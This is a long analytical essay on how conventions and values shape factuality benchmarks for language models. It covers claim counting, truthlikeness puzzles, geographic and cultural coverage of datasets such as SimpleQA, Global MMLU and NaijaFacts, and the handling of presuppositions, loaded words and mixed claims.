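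*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a two-sentence text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people excluding its overseas departments. The program VeriScore finds two claims, one per sentence. Another program, RefChecker, finds four because it treats the population, the year and the exclusion as separate claims. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50% by VeriScore's count and 75% by RefChecker's.

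These differences can matter less over many texts. Liu and colleagues compared VeriScore, RefChecker and their own method with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With every language model they used, all three methods' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.86 and 0.91. This is reassuring about the programs, although the human scores were themselves based on one way of dividing the biographies into facts.

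One way to count the facts in a text is to divide it until no further division is possible. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) takes this approach and, following the philosopher Bertrand Russell, defines an atomic claim as "an indivisible minimal fact". But whether a claim looks indivisible can depend on the language used to state it.

The philosopher David Miller showed this in 1974 with an example about the weather, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001). Suppose it is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A is that it is rainy and windy but not hot. Theory B is that it is none of the three. A seems closer to the truth because it has one error and B has three.

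Two new words can also describe the weather. It is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Someone who describes the weather as hot or not, Minnesotan or not, and Arizonan or not can state everything that someone using the ordinary words can.

| | In ordinary words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
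| Theory A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

According to theory A, it is rainy but not hot, so the weather is not Minnesotan. According to theory B, it is neither rainy nor hot, so the weather is Minnesotan, as it is in reality. The same reasoning applies to wind. If a benchmark asked three yes-or-no questions in ordinary words, a model that answered according to A would score 67% and one that answered according to B would score 0%. If it asked three questions in the new words instead, the scores would swap.

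Logic alone doesn't favour either set of words. We can describe "Minnesotan" as a compound of two simpler ideas, but someone who grew up with the new words could say the same about "rainy", which they would define as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

In Miller's argument, switching languages changes the number of errors, but both theories are false in both languages, and each answer is right or wrong regardless of anyone's preferences. The argument therefore shows that counting errors requires a convention about units, but it doesn't show that anyone must use moral or political values to choose one.

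### The ugly duckling theorem

Karl Popper, who began the modern study of closeness to the truth, compared theories by all their true and false consequences. Counting these might avoid the need to choose units, but it makes theories A and B in the weather example equally good. The weather has eight possible states, and we can identify each claim with the set of states in which it is true, which gives 2⁸, or 256, claims. Theory A picks out one state, so 128 of the claims follow from it. Of these, 64 are true in the actual state and 64 are false. The same is true of B and of every other false theory that picks out a single state.

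The physicist Satosi Watanabe had proved a general result of this kind, the ugly duckling theorem, in 1969. Any two different things share as many properties as any other two, provided that every possible property counts equally. An ugly duckling is then as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it. Given n things, a property shared by two of them is a set that contains both and may or may not contain each of the other n − 2. There are 2ⁿ⁻² such sets, whichever two things are chosen. By the same reasoning, there are also 2ⁿ⁻² properties that neither thing has, so any two things agree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible properties.

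With one duckling and two swans, for example, there are eight sets. The two swans are together in two of them, the set of just the swans and the set of all three birds. The duckling and the first swan are also together in two, the set of just those birds and the set of all three.

In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe grouped the theorem with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. He thought both showed a kind of relativity that comes from language and logic.

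The theorem matters when we describe a dataset as diverse. A sample is diverse if its members are not too similar, but if all properties count equally, every pair of questions is equally similar. SimpleQA's 119 questions about Colombian municipalities share a country and a topic, though the first letters of the towns' names may well be diverse. We can call the questions repetitive only if we give country and topic more weight than spelling.

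That judgment can be purely epistemic. Near-copies of a question add little evidence about what a model knows, whereas questions about towns that share only a first letter may each add something new. But a maker relies on a non-epistemic value if they want a sample to be diverse in nationality or gender so that the dataset treats people fairly.

### Natural properties

Many people will feel that "Minnesotan" and the stranger sets in Watanabe's proof aren't real properties. Some philosophers agree, and hold that certain properties match real divisions in nature while others are artificial. David Armstrong thought we would learn from developed science which are genuine. If he is right, we should count only errors about the genuine properties, and both Miller's reversal and Watanabe's tie disappear.

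The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the objection that we could not then estimate how close a theory is to the truth until we knew which properties were genuine. A defender can answer that we also have evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether a property plays a part in causes and effects. Rain makes streets wet, but "Minnesotan" weather has no consistent effect on them because it includes both hot rain and cool sunshine.

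Pavel Tichý replied instead that the two languages don't describe the same possibilities, because how close the possibilities are to one another differs between the languages. If he is right, A can be closer to the truth in one language and B in the other without contradiction. But someone who has to pick a list of questions would still have two lists and no reason to prefer either.

I find Armstrong's approach more useful for datasets, but it doesn't go far.

 

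It explains why a question about rain is better than one about Minnesotan weather, but not how much weight to give questions about rain compared with wind, or law compared with medicine. The properties that physicists might single out, such as mass and charge, rarely come up in questions about case law or pop albums.

### Weights for a purpose

A stated purpose can settle much of what natural properties leave open. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, consider a user who asks how many planets the solar system has. A long response that says nine can still score highly if its other claims are true, because the wrong number is only one claim among many. When they used a language model to falsify the most important piece of information in responses to 6,733 queries, scores on a standard measure that counts every claim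 equally fell by only about 5–7%.

Wanner and colleagues therefore propose scoring the vital claims separately. Their judgment that "eight" is vital follows from what the user asked and need not involve any moral or political value, so people who hold different values could agree on it.

A query doesn't always settle the weights so neatly. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the query and for how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculate

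importance = α × relevance + β × centrality,

where the designer chooses α and β. Suppose one fact has the top rating for relevance and the bottom one for centrality, while another has a middling relevance and the top centrality. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the first fact is slightly more important, at 0.70 to 0.65. With both set to 0.5, it is much less important, at 0.50 to 0.75. Choosing these numbers may be no more than a convention, but a designer who chose them to protect patients from dangerous omissions would be making a moral judgment.

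A dataset's purpose can also determine how much weight each subject gets. For an English legal chatbot, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* selected questions that combined law, reasoning and free-form writing. Qwen3-30B came first on these questions, although the larger Qwen3-Next-80B had come first on a general mix of subjects. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets users choose and weight topics. A company making a tutoring app, for example, can leave out software development and give more weight to school subjects.

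Once the purpose is definite enough, finding the right weights is largely an empirical task, such as counting how often users ask about each topic. But weighting by queries gives the most influence to the people who ask the most, and on LMArena they seem to have included many programmers. Counting each user equally would give a different average, as would giving more weight to topics where errors do more harm. Researchers can measure how the model performs on each of these averages, but choosing one for a public ranking means deciding whose needs the ranking should serve.

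## Places, languages and cultures represented

People in many countries use the same language models, so whose needs a benchmark serves depends partly on which places its questions cover. A benchmark may have too few questions about a country, or plenty of questions about things few people there care about. Models may also answer good questions badly, which is a fault in the models. Measuring one of these problems gives little evidence about the others. For instance, SimpleQA has many questions about Colombia, but most are about founding dates, which few residents need to know.

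### How many questions concern each place

Many questions do not name a country, so counting them by place requires an indirect method. *Dataset Geography* (Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2021) used software to find the people, places and organisations in each question and look them up in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A person counted towards the countries of their birth, death and citizenship, so Albert Einstein counted for both Germany and the United States. Copernicus counted only for Poland, because the method ignored states that no longer exist.

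The comparison covered the English questions in four datasets. The questions in Natural Questions came from Google searches, and annotators wrote those in the other three from Wikipedia text.

| Dataset | Mentions linked to English-speaking countries (%) | Countries never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80 | 49 |
| SQuAD | 63 | 93 |
| TyDi QA | 57 | 113 |
| MLQA | 53 | 80 |

Faisal and colleagues call Natural Questions exemplary, though they note that its size helps, since a larger dataset will mention more countries. The 80% could also reflect a lopsided mix of countries, because a dataset solely about the United States would score 100%. India ranked third in Natural Questions but seventh in SQuAD, and the three Wikipedia-based datasets had almost nothing on Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. In all four datasets, economic output explained 51–56% of the variation in how often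 countries were mentioned, while population explained 27–40%.

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) drew 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and at least three annotators judged whether each question required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 28% did and were labeled culturally sensitive. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Every sampled question in the Moral Scenarios subject was labeled culturally sensitive because the subject's instructions specify moral standards in the US.

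Developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages, so a model tested in Swahili may still face questions about American history and law. Singh and colleagues argue that this distorts rankings. They ranked 14 models on a whole sample of questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, there were on average 5.7 rank changes per language on the culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest.

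Culture may not be the main reason the rankings differ. Questions that aren't culturally sensitive make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will resemble the overall ranking anyway. Of the culturally sensitive questions, 56% are from the humanities, compared with 10% of the rest. A model that is good at philosophy could therefore rank higher on the culturally sensitive questions, whatever it knows about any particular culture.

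### Translated questions and local ones

A dataset can mention a country often even if nobody there helped make it. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 13,462 records of language datasets from computational linguistics papers. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, foreign institutions produced most of the datasets about the country without a local partner. Nigerian institutions helped produce 22% of the records about Nigeria, while Chinese institutions helped produce 75% of those about China. The catalogue covers all kinds of language datasets, not just factual ones, and it assigns researchers to countries by institution, so a Nigerian working at an American university counts as American.

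Translating a question does not change the place it is about. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions, many of them about the United States. Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had it professionally translated into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They considered replacing the American subjects with local ones but kept them so that they could compare the same questions across languages. The Basque version therefore still includes a question about what US law forbids people to do to a flag.

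Six models trained to follow instructions gave truthful answers 76.5% of the time in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque. This is fairly good evidence that the models are less truthful in Basque, although the grading program's scores also matched human judgments less closely in that language. These results don't measure how much the models know about the Basque Country.

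VeritasQA, another benchmark, keeps only the 288 TruthfulQA questions whose answers do not depend on place or time, and adds 65 new ones. This avoids favouring one country's laws and proverbs, but leaves out much of what people need to know about their own country. Calvo Figueras and colleagues think a test of truthfulness should include such facts. They also found that models did much better on the 288 universal questions, with some scoring close to 90%, so a test made only of these would soon be too easy.

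Other researchers have written questions locally from the start. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 99 subtopics in Chinese. It changes which facts count as worth asking about, but largely keeps SimpleQA's idea of what a fact looks like by requiring short answers that never change.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) contains 500 questions in each of 31 languages. Hupkes and Bogoychev took passages from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. Annotators rated each passage from 1, for a topic specific to the language, to 5, for one known worldwide. Hupkes and Bogoychev dropped passages rated above 3, and native speakers wrote questions about the rest. Local people therefore influenced the selection, but only those who read Wikipedia.

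Hupkes and Bogoychev also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages. For some languages, a model's score on the translated questions differed from its score on the local ones by as much as 22 points, so a developer who relied on translations could easily misjudge which languages needed work. The ranking of the 11 models was the same on both sets of questions. This seems to conflict with *Global MMLU*, but Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged each model's scores over all the languages before ranking the models, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. For eight of the 11 models, the average difference was less than one point.

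In a more recent benchmark, *MSQA*, one model's scores varied widely between languages. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write the benchmark's 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources. The researchers found direct evidence in English for the answers to only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 out of 100 in French but 11.3 in Chinese, where the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9. Opus 4.7 declined to answer 39% of all questions, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6, so its low score in Chinese may reflect a greater tendency to decline as well as gaps in knowledge.

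Qwen 3.5 Plus came second on both SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA but eighth on MSQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that factual accuracy in one language is a poor guide to knowledge of many cultures. They may be right, but the three tests also differ in topics and difficulty. Scores are hard to compare even across languages within MSQA, because its Japanese questions are harder than its Thai ones.

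### How well models answer

To find out whether models know less about some countries than others, researchers need to ask comparable questions about each. *WorldBench* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on 11 national statistics, such as population and carbon dioxide emissions, using World Bank figures as the reference answers. Error rates were 1.5 times higher for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America.

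The gap remains in newer models. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about population and health in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote the questions, each available in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. In English, the models averaged about 50% on the UK and US questions and 20% on the Nigerian ones. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored 66–79% on the UK and US questions, but no model scored above 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language.

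Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered the average score by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22–24 points for the other two countries. The drop was smaller for Nigeria, probably because the models knew so few of the answers to begin with. Letting the models answer Yorùbá questions in English raised their scores by only 1.9 points.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. One 2024 survey report supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so the test covers a narrow range of knowledge about Nigeria. An AI research assistant found the UK and US answers, which people then checked. Models may be more likely to have learned figures that such an assistant can find.

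Afolabi and colleagues wrote 118–125 English questions about each of Africa's 54 countries and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. It answered 96% of the questions on culture correctly, 98% of those on politics and 26% of those on statistics. It scored 40% overall because four fifths of the questions were statistical, and would have scored 73% if the three subjects had counted equally. Someone who asked only about capitals, leaders and landmarks would conclude that the model is very accurate about Africa.

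The size of the gap also depends on the task. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, found that models working from memory were only 1 to 6 percentage points more accurate on high-income regions than on others.

A benchmark with few questions about a region will hide poor performance there. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. This barely affected their overall scores, because 78% of the questions were about North America.

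### *Whose Facts Count?*

In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) tried to measure how well SimpleQA represents different places and ways of knowing. They work in culturally responsive evaluation, a tradition which holds that people affected by an evaluation should have a say in its standards. They audited every question in SimpleQA and 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena).

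Zahra and colleagues found that 362 SimpleQA questions, or 8.4%, referred to the Global South, meaning roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Without the 128 questions about Colombia, 234 remained, or 5.41% of the dataset. They argue that the Colombian questions add little to the dataset's cultural range, and give the example of Sonsón, whose official founding date leaves out the place's history before it became a municipality.

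They also classified the 15,401 web addresses SimpleQA lists as sources. English Wikipedia accounted for 39.6%, other English-language sources for 59.4% and Wikipedia in other languages for 1.0%. These figures add up to 100%, which would mean that no trainer cited a non-English page outside Wikipedia. That would be surprising in a dataset with so many Colombian towns, and the result may have more to do with how they sorted the pages.

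The main part of the audit is a rubric with six criteria. Each question gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion, and a higher total means a greater "cultural responsiveness deficit". The table gives SimpleQA's average score on each criterion and the agreement between two people who scored 52 of the questions by hand. An agreement of 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and a negative number is worse than chance.

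| Part of the rubric | A question gets 2 points if | Average | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western referent | it makes sense only within a Western framework | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Accessibility of evidence | only English archives can answer it | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Single truth | it demands exactly one answer | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Individualist framing | it treats an individual as the sole agent | 0.07 | −0.24 |
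| Global South | it leaves out the Global South or presents it as a colonial grant | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| Oral knowledge | only written archives can answer it | 0.18 | 0.76 |

SimpleQA's average total was 1.78 out of 12. This number is hard to interpret because a program scored all the questions, and its scores do not match the rubric. Every SimpleQA question is supposed to have one indisputable answer, so each should get 2 points for single truth, but 76% got none. Over 90% of the questions do not refer to the Global South, so they should get 2 points for leaving it out, but none of them did. Correcting the Global South scores alone would roughly double the average.

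Zahra and colleagues gave every question 1 point for accessibility of evidence, meaning that sources are mainly in English but alternatives exist. Yet they write in their abstract that every question requires English-language archives, which would earn 2 points. They also gave 1 point to all 600 Arena prompts, although nearly a quarter were in other languages and none had a reference answer that needed a source. Because the scores are all the same, they cannot be used to identify questions whose evidence is harder to access.

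Another problem is that the two raters agreed less than would be expected by chance on individualist framing and the Global South, even after they had tried to reconcile their differences. Zahra and colleagues acknowledge that these parts need more work. They also had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, score the 52 questions. Its scores matched the program's on 98% of the questions for accessibility of evidence, where the program gave every question the same score, but on only 25% for oral knowledge.

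To show that the rubric could recognise better questions, Zahra and colleagues wrote 50 of their own, on subjects such as oral traditions, non-Western mathematics and community knowledge. These averaged 0.64 points, compared with 1.78 for SimpleQA. But 1 point of the 1.14-point difference comes from accessibility of evidence, on which all 50 new questions scored 0. On the other five parts combined, the new questions averaged 0.64 and SimpleQA averaged 0.78. People who know a rubric can write questions that do well on it, so even a larger difference would not have shown that the new questions make a better test.

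Zahra and colleagues also report that questions about the Global South had higher deficits than other questions even without the Colombian ones. But the three groups they compared add up to 4,326, the size of the whole dataset, so they cannot have removed the Colombian questions altogether.

### Values in an audit

Zahra and colleagues are open about their values. They describe their backgrounds, which include fieldwork with Rohingya refugees, and say that a different rubric would have produced different findings.

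One of the questions with the highest deficit, at 7 points, is about when a former president of Pakistan became Speaker of the National Assembly. Questions about video games had the lowest average deficit of any topic. By this measure, replacing questions about Pakistani politics with questions about video games would make SimpleQA more culturally responsive, though a student in Lahore might well prefer the opposite. The rubric builds in one answer to the value-laden question of whether a country's parliamentary records are part of its own knowledge or a narrow, official version of it.

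An audit can still be useful. Weber's distinction applies to auditors as well as to the people they audit. Auditors may use their values to decide which features to look for, but whether a question has a given feature should not depend on who is looking. The audit's scores fail this test, which is its main weakness. The count of 362 questions does better, because people with other values could repeat it once they had agreed on a list of countries.

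### Four standards of fair coverage

Calling 8.4% too low requires some idea of the right figure. A dataset's maker could give each country the same number of questions, or allocate them in proportion to each country's population, its speakers of the dataset's language, or its users of the model.

Suppose a model is tested on an English benchmark of 300 questions about three countries. Country A has 10 million people, of whom 9 million speak English and 6 million use the model. Country B has 90 million people, 30 million English speakers and 3 million users. Country C has 900 million people, 61 million English speakers and 1 million users. The model answers 90% of the questions about A correctly, 60% of those about B and 30% of those about C.

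| Standard | Questions on A | Questions on B | Questions on C | Model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal by country | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| By population | 3 | 27 | 270 | 33 |
| By speakers | 27 | 90 | 183 | 44 |
| By users | 180 | 90 | 30 | 75 |

The four standards agree only if the countries have the same numbers of people, speakers and users.

Including the same number of examples from each country lets researchers measure each country about equally well, which helps them find gaps. Afolabi and colleagues did roughly this for Africa. But it gives each person in a small country far more weight than each person in a large one, and it requires choosing a list of countries. Nwatu and colleagues used a list of 197, including Taiwan and Kosovo, which not every government would accept as countries.

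Allocating questions by population treats people equally, but leaves too few questions to measure how well a model performs on small countries. It would also require correcting for online text, which does not follow population closely. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, found correlations with population of 0.60 for social media and 0.49 for web pages, and studied how to reweight such collections.

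The speaker standard suits a dataset in one language, but speakers of a language may live in very different places. Brazil and Portugal account for about 69% of the country links in *AtlasNLP*'s Portuguese records. *MultiLoKo* uses a different standard, giving every language the same number of questions, so Swedish gets as many as Hindi despite having far fewer speakers.

Allocating test questions in proportion to a model's current users gives the best estimate of how often it misinforms them. However, current users may differ from potential users. English made up 76.3% of the Arena prompts that Zahra and colleagues sampled, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese made up 1.8%, compared with 19.4%. If people stop using a model because it knows little about their country, the test will include fewer questions about that country, and the model's score will rise.

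A dataset's makers can avoid part of the conflict by collecting the same number of questions for each country and publishing a score under each standard. But all four standards concern only the number of questions, so a dataset could satisfy any of them even if every question were about the founding date of a town.

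## How questions and answers are worded

After choosing a fact, a dataset's maker has to decide how to word it. Sometimes a small change removes an unwanted implication, as when a question asks for the official founding date of the Colombian town of Sonsón instead of when the town began. Other judgments are harder to remove because rewording the question requires another choice.

### Presuppositions

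A presupposition is something a person must accept to answer a question directly. "Who discovered America?" presupposes that somebody did. Answering "Columbus" implies that the continent was undiscovered before he arrived, although people had lived there for thousands of years. Answering "Leif Erikson", the Norse explorer who arrived around the year 1000, has the same problem. But anyone can accept "Columbus" as the answer to "Who commanded the Spanish expedition that reached the Bahamas in 1492?"

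*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested how models handle false presuppositions. One question is "Why shouldn't you sit close to the television?" The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, replied that sitting close can damage your eyes, which the paper counted as false. The smallest version replied that you should sit close to the television because it is a television, which the paper counted as true. Another question asks for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire. The reference answer is that you don't need one, because vampires are not real.

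Natural Questions leaves questions with a false assumption unanswered, whereas TruthfulQA rewards a model for correcting the assumption. Either rule works for a question that assumes vampires exist, but neither works well for one that assumes Columbus discovered America, because that dispute is about what "discovered" should mean. People on both sides may agree completely on who arrived and when.

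### Unstated places and times

The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimates that 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used version of Natural Questions, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them.

Questions whose answers depend on time are common in datasets because annotators give the current answer. Annotators often reject questions whose answers depend on place because they cannot agree on which place to assume, so Zhang and Choi had to create such questions by deleting place names from existing ones. A question that depends on place is more likely to stay in a dataset if all the annotators assume the same country, and they may then not notice their assumption.

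A model's answers can also favor some places over others when a question names none. On such questions, a system that looked for answers in Wikipedia gave the correct answer for the United States in 23.8% of 42 examples, for India in 10% of 20 examples, and for rarely mentioned places in only 2.9% of examples. The American and Indian figures are rough because the samples are small, but the difference between the United States and the rarely mentioned places is large.

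Adding the place to the question raised the system's overall accuracy from 6.1% to 25%. The researchers scored 34% on a sample, partly because the grading required an exact match. Adding a date lowered accuracy slightly, from 19.4% to 18.6%. The date helped when the answer had just changed, but on questions whose answers did not depend on the date, accuracy fell from 44.2% to 28.8%, apparently because the extra words interfered with how the system processed the question. Further training on dated questions raised its overall accuracy to 23%. Current models are much stronger and may not have this weakness, but they still can't determine which country a question is about if the question doesn't specify one.

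Legal questions need a jurisdiction to have definite answers, and TruthfulQA often supplies one. It includes questions about which relatives you may not marry in California and what is illegal when driving in Texas. Naming a country may not be enough. Lin and colleagues give "In the UK, it is illegal to hit your children" as an example of a mostly untrue answer. Scotland had banned the practice in 2020, but English law still allowed "reasonable punishment".

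### Contested categories

The answer to "How many countries are there?" depends on what counts as a country. The United Nations has 193 members, and its two permanent observers, the Holy See and Palestine, bring the total to 195. The list of 197 that Nwatu and colleagues used also includes Taiwan and Kosovo. People may agree about which government controls each territory and which other governments recognise it, yet still give different totals.

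Researchers have studied the same problem with less contentious categories. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, give the example of a question about how many episodes the second season of the cartoon *The Seven Deadly Sins* has. The answer is 25 without a special episode and 26 with it. They paid people to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 NQ-Open questions, and to rewrite each ambiguous question as several questions with one answer each. More than half of the questions set aside for evaluating models had several answers.

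Many of the ambiguities became apparent only during the search. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" has two possible answers, because the film premiered on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November. Even careful workers missed some answers. On a scale where 100 means identical lists, two workers' answers to the same question scored 60.8 on average. This casts some doubt on SimpleQA's rule that every answer be indisputable, since two trainers may agree only because neither searched far enough.

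Whether to include a special in a series' episode count is a matter of convention that few people care about, but governments and Taiwan's residents have a stake in whether Taiwan is counted as a country. A dataset's maker can instead ask how many members the United Nations has, and everyone will accept the answer. But if the maker uses UN membership for every list of countries, the dataset will have no questions about Taiwan.

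Disagreements about categories can also look like factual errors. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* (Allen and Groth, 2025) distinguishes factual disagreements, such as whether a tomato is healthier than an apple, from disagreements about whether to call a tomato a fruit. Allen and Groth gave nine models 250 statements from Wikidata, each with a related Wikipedia passage, and asked whether the statements were true. On average, the models rejected 24.6% of them. Based on the models' explanations, GPT-4o attributed about two fifths of the rejections, or 9.7% of all statements, to disagreement about the meaning of words.

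For example, Claude 3 Haiku rejected the statement that chocolate is made from sugar. Its explanation was that the passage described sugar as an addition to sweeten chocolate, not as a primary ingredient. A benchmark would normally record this as a mistake about chocolate.

The 9.7% figure is uncertain because no person checked GPT-4o's classifications. The proportion was highest, at 26.4%, for a small model from Mistral that rejected half of the statements, so some of these cases may have been confusion. A disagreement about words also doesn't have to involve moral or political values, as the chocolate example shows.

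### Loaded words

Wikipedia requires a neutral point of view, so its editors often argue about thick terms such as "terrorist" and "massacre", which both describe and evaluate. For *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky collected 16,819 short edits that editors said were meant to make articles more neutral. One editor changed "Colombian terrorist groups" to "Colombian paramilitary groups". Another changed a statement that Israeli forces had "liberated" the eastern half of Jerusalem to say that they had "captured" it.

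In a sample of 100 edits, 57% concerned framing, which includes words of praise and words that only one side of a dispute would use. The other 43% concerned what the wording implied about the truth of a claim. For example, saying that research "revealed" an effect implies that the effect exists, whereas "indicated" leaves room for doubt. One edit in this group changed "murdered three policemen" to "killed three policemen" in an article about the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly.

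Biased words are easy to miss. Recasens and colleagues showed people sentences in which an editor had replaced one word to make the sentence more neutral, and asked them to find that word. They found it only 30% of the time. Checking the sentences against Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid identified the right word in 10% of them. Both figures count only the editor's choice as correct, so some readers marked wrong may have picked another biased word.

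Correcting writers does not necessarily teach them to write neutrally. According to *Mind Your POV* (2018), biased language in Wikipedia articles decreased after someone tagged them as not neutral, but corrections did not significantly change most of the measured word habits of individual editors. Dataset makers should therefore check entries as well as instruct their writers.

A more neutral word may also change the factual claim. In Colombia, replacing "terrorist" with "paramilitary" could change which group is meant, because "paramilitary" usually refers to right-wing armed groups, while many people have also used "terrorist" for left-wing guerrillas. A jury convicted Kelly of murdering one of the three policemen. Saying he "killed" all three avoids a judgment about the other two deaths but leaves out the murder conviction.

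### Can a thick term be split in two?

Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, think we can always separate a thick term into a neutral description and an evaluation. On this separability view, to call someone "selfish" is to say that they put their own interests ahead of other people's and that this is bad. Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam rejected the view. Putnam argued, in a passage quoted by the Mises Review, that nobody can give the descriptive meaning of "cruel" without using that word or a synonym.

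The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out a related argument by John McDowell:

1. Suppose a thick term splits into an evaluation and a neutral description that fits exactly the same cases. An outsider could then learn to apply the term correctly without understanding the evaluation.
2. An outsider could not do this.
3. Therefore, the term does not split in this way.

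The second premise is plausible for a word like "lewd". Someone who cannot imagine the sexual morality behind the word would struggle to predict which new cases people will call lewd.

Defenders of separability reply that the neutral part of a thick term's meaning need not fit exactly the same cases as the term itself. Stephan Burton suggests that a thick term means something like "bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of" the behaviour described. "Selfish" then applies only to some instances of putting oneself first, and the description alone does not determine which. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka similarly propose that "distributively just" means good because of properties that the term's meaning only partly specifies.

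These replies answer McDowell's argument, but they don't give dataset makers a neutral substitute for "selfish". If Burton is right, a list of everyone who puts themselves first would include people who are not selfish.

Often, a question only has to identify a particular event. For example, "When was the Boston Massacre?" can become "In what year did British soldiers fire on a crowd in Boston, killing five people?" The answer is still 1770, whether or not the new wording captures the meaning of "massacre".

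This method fails when the question is about the category itself. To count the massacres in a war, someone has to decide how many deaths make a killing a massacre and whether the victims must be unarmed. Stating these rules lets others check the count, but the choice of rules still determines which killings are included.

### Mixed claims

Some words carry value judgments without sounding loaded, such as "well-being" in the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. The philosopher Alexandrova discusses this claim in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* Psychologists disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasant emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or good functioning. A study that measures only emotions cannot rate a tortured artist as doing well, however much she endorses her own life.

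Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relationship mixed if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. (A prudential judgment is about what is good for a person.) Her examples of such variables include health and unemployment. Evidence can strongly support a mixed claim, but whether the claim is true depends partly on how the variable is defined.

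The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could avoid the value judgment by using a standard without endorsing it. Following his suggestion, one might write "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes are associated with lower well-being." People who think well-being is something else can accept this sentence.

Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose the definition. Using the community's own definition does not help, because its members disagree. Using every definition is impossible, since religious and philosophical traditions offer many more, such as knowledge of God. Scientists also cannot leave the choice to philosophers or the public, because similar judgments recur throughout the research, such as which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She adds that scientists' findings bear on these judgments. For example, developmental psychologists value children's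 attachment to their carers partly because they know what happens to orphans in institutions.

Nagel's method is still useful for datasets. Once a question names the definition and how researchers measured it, the reference answer no longer depends on which definition is best. The maker's values still affect which definitions appear, but even the value-free ideal lets values guide which facts to include. However, the answer is then less informative about what the reader probably wanted to know. For example, someone deciding whether to move closer to work wants to know about their well-being rather than questionnaire scores.

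Sometimes the choice of definition makes no difference. One of Alexandrova's rules for mixed claims is to check whether their value presuppositions are invariant to disagreements. If long commutes were associated with lower well-being on every definition the parties took seriously, a dataset could mark that claim as true without taking sides.

### TruthfulQA's standard of literal truth

Lin and colleagues wrote all of TruthfulQA's questions themselves. They wanted to find "imitative falsehoods", which models produce because the same falsehoods are common in their training text. They began with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and removed those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. With that experience, they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The 817 questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy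 theories.

The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type, as one would expect if they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly.

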